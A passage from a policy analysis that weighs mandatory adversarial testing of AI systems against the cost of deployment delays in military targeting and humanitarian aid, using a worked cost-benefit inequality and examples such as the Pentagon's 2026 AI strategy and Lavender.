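If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacked, a more robust one could lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, to 94.05%, and still be worth having.

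Under the same model, the acceptable loss is much larger where attacks are common or unusually harmful. If a tenth of the reports that reach a conflict classifier come from someone trying to mislead it, the acceptable loss rises to 9.5 points. If only 1% do, but an error caused by an attacker does 20 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss is about 16 points under Raff and colleagues' full equation. They name governments and their suppliers as exceptions, because their adversaries are other states with enormous resources.

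Their case studies also leave out attacks that people carried out without machine learning, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts. The army press office, with one writer and an afternoon, is this kind of attacker.

The paper argues against building expensive models, but it does recommend testing. It advises organisations at high risk to list the plausible attacks on each model and find out which ones the model is vulnerable to. It also recommends that everyone check a random sample of a system's predictions against carefully confirmed answers to estimate how many result from an attack. A mandate could require only these steps and let each organisation decide whether to respond with a better model, a second source or a paper form.

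Microsoft's history is a better argument against compulsion, since nobody forced the company to change how it developed software. But its products had failed publicly, and its customers could complain or buy something else. When a classifier removes an attacked village from a map, the survivors are not customers, and they will probably never learn why no help came. An organisation will tend to test too little if it pays for the tests and other people are harmed when it skips them, even if its staff are conscientious.

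Legal requirements can also fail. Kane and Chaudhry report that Congress, in the defence act for 2026, provided for a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI. The deadlines for all three have passed, and none of them exists. A department can fail to build what a law orders it to build. But if a rule forbids use of a system until a test is complete, a department that neglects the test loses the system it wanted. It will then press for more testers or for a waiver, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how hard the waiver is to get.

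### The harm prevented exceeds the cost of delay

The Department of War (2026) argued for speed in its AI strategy of 9 January. It described military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future and said the side that learns fastest will win. It accepted that models will not always do what their users intend, but held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also argued that soldiers with a model months or years old are at a disadvantage, because the newest models are smarter and more robust.

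Three measures follow from this reasoning. Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and the department will make this a primary criterion in future purchases. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department will also give AI to operators, collect their feedback within days and update the software faster than an enemy can adapt. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate where they hold up experiments and fielding. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

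The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which followed on 5 June, is more balanced. It calls for national-security staff to get the most advanced models "without delay" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, orders rigorous testing, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift from governance first to adoption first. That fairly describes the memorandum's emphasis, but its public text contains neither the 30-day deadline that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to it nor a board that can waive tests. Both come from the January strategy.

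The argument for deploying AI quickly has merit. Soldiers and civilians also die under the methods that AI would replace, and according to the memorandum, AI is expected to make strikes more precise and reduce harm to civilians. The case is stronger for office work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* says AI can help write contracts in hours instead of weeks and give earlier warnings of maintenance problems, and it argues that treating AI as something that needs more research will impede these uses. Supporters can also point to the Iran campaign. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that the campaign had settled whether AI-enabled warfare works, and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users.

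Kane and Chaudhry partly agree, and think many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal. But they reply that speed depends on testing, because operators stop using a model once its unexplained failures lead them to distrust it. A waiver also can't fix the Pentagon's shortage of testers. Since the staff cuts of 2025, its operational test office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The office responsible for AI assurance has lost staff too. Meanwhile, the department has gone from one to eight approved suppliers of advanced models for its most secret networks.

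Their most useful proposal separates two checks that cause delay. The first is the security review that determines whether software may run on a government network. It can take 12 to 18 months, by which time a model may be obsolete, so they would grant provisional approval and monitor the software continuously. The second check tests whether the system does what its supplier claims, under what conditions, and how it fails. They would keep this check independent and never relax it. It would compare the system's accuracy with that of human analysts, include adversarial tests, and measure how carefully operators check the output at wartime speed.

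Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but people with other priorities have reached a similar view. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) wants the Pentagon to accept more risk and discard failures quickly, yet concludes that testing should be "modernized, not eliminated", partly because drastically cutting it could discourage adoption.

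The war is weaker evidence for the value of speed than the Pentagon's testimony implies. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, yet the fighting was still going on in late November. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war shows that a military can find targets quickly without winning, though one war can't show what a slower campaign would have achieved.

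Learning through use also depends on somebody noticing the mistakes. An officer who asks a model to draft a contract will see a missing clause the same day. A protection officer won't see that a village is missing from a map, and a pilot may never learn that a targeted vehicle was a decoy. In such cases, months of use can produce little feedback except the impression that the system is doing well, while the enemy learns by watching which vehicles survive.

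When testing delays an aid organisation's use of AI, people can go without help. Access Now's *Buyer beware* reports that some organisations turn to chatbots because they lack money or can't reach the people who need them. If a flood has cut the roads and the telephone line has two staff, some people may get no answer at all without an untested assistant. But a chatbot can also harm the people it is meant to help. The same article describes how a product update switched on unexpected AI features in an American non-profit's chatbot, which then gave vulnerable people misleading and even harmful responses.

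Whether to wait can be written as an inequality. Testing first is worthwhile if

p × f × H > T + D

Here p is the chance that the system has a serious flaw, and f is the chance that the test leads to a fix. H is the harm the flaw would otherwise do before someone noticed it, allowing for the chance that nobody exploits it. T is the cost of the test, and D is the harm done by the delay. H, T and D must be in the same unit, so the following example measures each in people who go without help. T is then the number of people the agency could have helped with the money spent on the test.

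Both sets of numbers are illustrative. They describe the same software and the same six-week test, but in the first case staff can do the work by hand during the test, and in the second nobody can.

| | Staff do the work meanwhile | No service meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious flaw (p) | 40% | 40% |
| Chance the test leads to a fix (f) | 50% | 50% |
| Harm from the flaw (H) | 600 people | 600 people |
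| **Expected harm prevented** | **120 people** | **120 people** |
| Cost of the test (T) | 40 people | 40 people |
| Cost of six weeks' delay (D) | 6 × 5 = 30 people | 6 × 50 = 300 people |
| **Total cost** | **70 people** | **340 people** |
| Better choice | Test first | Don't wait six weeks |

In the first case, testing prevents more harm than it causes. In the second, a strict mandate would leave 220 more people without help than it protected, but a short test before launch is still worthwhile. Suppose a one-week test harms the equivalent of 10 people and has only a 30% chance of leading to a fix. It would prevent harm to 0.4 × 0.3 × 600 = 72 people and harm the equivalent of 10 + 50 = 60. The longer test can continue while the service runs.

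In the first case, the test is worth its cost only if f, the chance that it leads to a fix, is at least 29%, because 70 / (0.4 × 600) = 0.29. An organisation that has already announced the launch date, or has nobody who can change the software, may fall below that. The test would then waste money unless somebody outside the project could stop the launch.

The same reasoning answers part of the Pentagon's complaint about old models. Even if a new version appeared every month and a test took six weeks, a mandate would let soldiers keep using the version that had passed. They would go without only the new version's improvements for those weeks, and for most updates that loss is far smaller than the value of the whole system. The loss could be large if the new version fixed a weakness that an enemy was already exploiting, which is a good reason to test such a repair first and quickly.

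The Pentagon's strategy may still be right about some military systems. Software that detects incoming missiles could save many lives in its first week, and delaying it for a long test might do more harm than the test prevented. But the strategy gives no figures for the harm from delay or from inadequate testing, and it applies the same deadline to software that drafts letters and software that chooses targets. The case for testing before deployment is strongest where people can do the work in the meantime, where mistakes are permanent and where nobody would notice them. Targeting meets the last two conditions, and often the first. An information line set up after a sudden displacement may meet none of them, if its users can report wrong answers.

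An exception for emergencies should require a short test, set an end date and limit the system to decisions that people can reverse. Someone other than the office that wants the system should grant the exception, and a board whose purpose is to remove barriers is a poor choice.

### Permission after testing is better than refusal

Some people think certain uses should be forbidden however well the software performs. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Anthropic insisted on keeping the ability to limit the use of its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Access Now describes a debate about whether humanitarian organisations should use AI at all.

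An adversarial test can't settle such disagreements, because it measures whether the output stays correct under pressure, not whether anyone should act on it. Suppose testing and repairs had cut Lavender's reported error rate from 10% to 2%. About 740 people would have been listed by mistake instead of 3,700, an enormous difference for the 2,960 people left off the list. But someone who believes that no machine should compile a list of people to kill would still object, and an officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could cite the test to defend such a brief review.

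Robustness can make a harmful use of AI worse. A woman in an occupied town who wears a patterned scarf to evade surveillance is safer if the system is easy to fool. Testers who find that weakness and get it fixed have done their job well, but they have also made her less safe.

A certificate also changes the public debate. Before a test, a minister has to explain why the police need a system that predicts who will commit a crime. Afterwards, the minister can reply that independent experts have examined it, and many listeners will accept this as a justification, even though the experts never considered whether the police need the system. By then the organisation has also spent money and staff time on the test, so it is harder to abandon the system than it was at the start.

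Defenders of testing can reply that refusal is often not an option. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and added suppliers. Its January strategy requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", and NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. If an army will use AI for targeting whatever its critics think, the remaining choice is between a tested system and an untested one. Kane and Chaudhry see a problem with private companies making such policy decisions. They add that a department that can't check its own systems has a weak claim to decide alone which uses are appropriate.

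That reply is convincing about an army in the middle of a war. It is much weaker for a charity or a parliament that can still decline, because it assumes a decision they have not yet made. They should first decide whether the use is acceptable, and pay for a test only if it is. The EU's AI Act takes this approach with a few practices, which it bans whatever the test results. One is predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. SAFE AI similarly asks whether AI is the right tool before anyone builds it.

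Test results can also help people who want to refuse an AI system. It is easier to persuade a director to abandon a classifier that misses half of the manipulated Hausa reports than one that only seems troubling. But the results help only if evaluators are free to publish bad ones, and they don't help people who object to a system that works.

The wording of the certificate can limit the damage. It should name the decision, the attacks and the failure rate, and end by stating that the evaluators did not consider whether the use was lawful or right. A minister could still cite the certificate in parliament, but an opponent could quote that final statement in reply.
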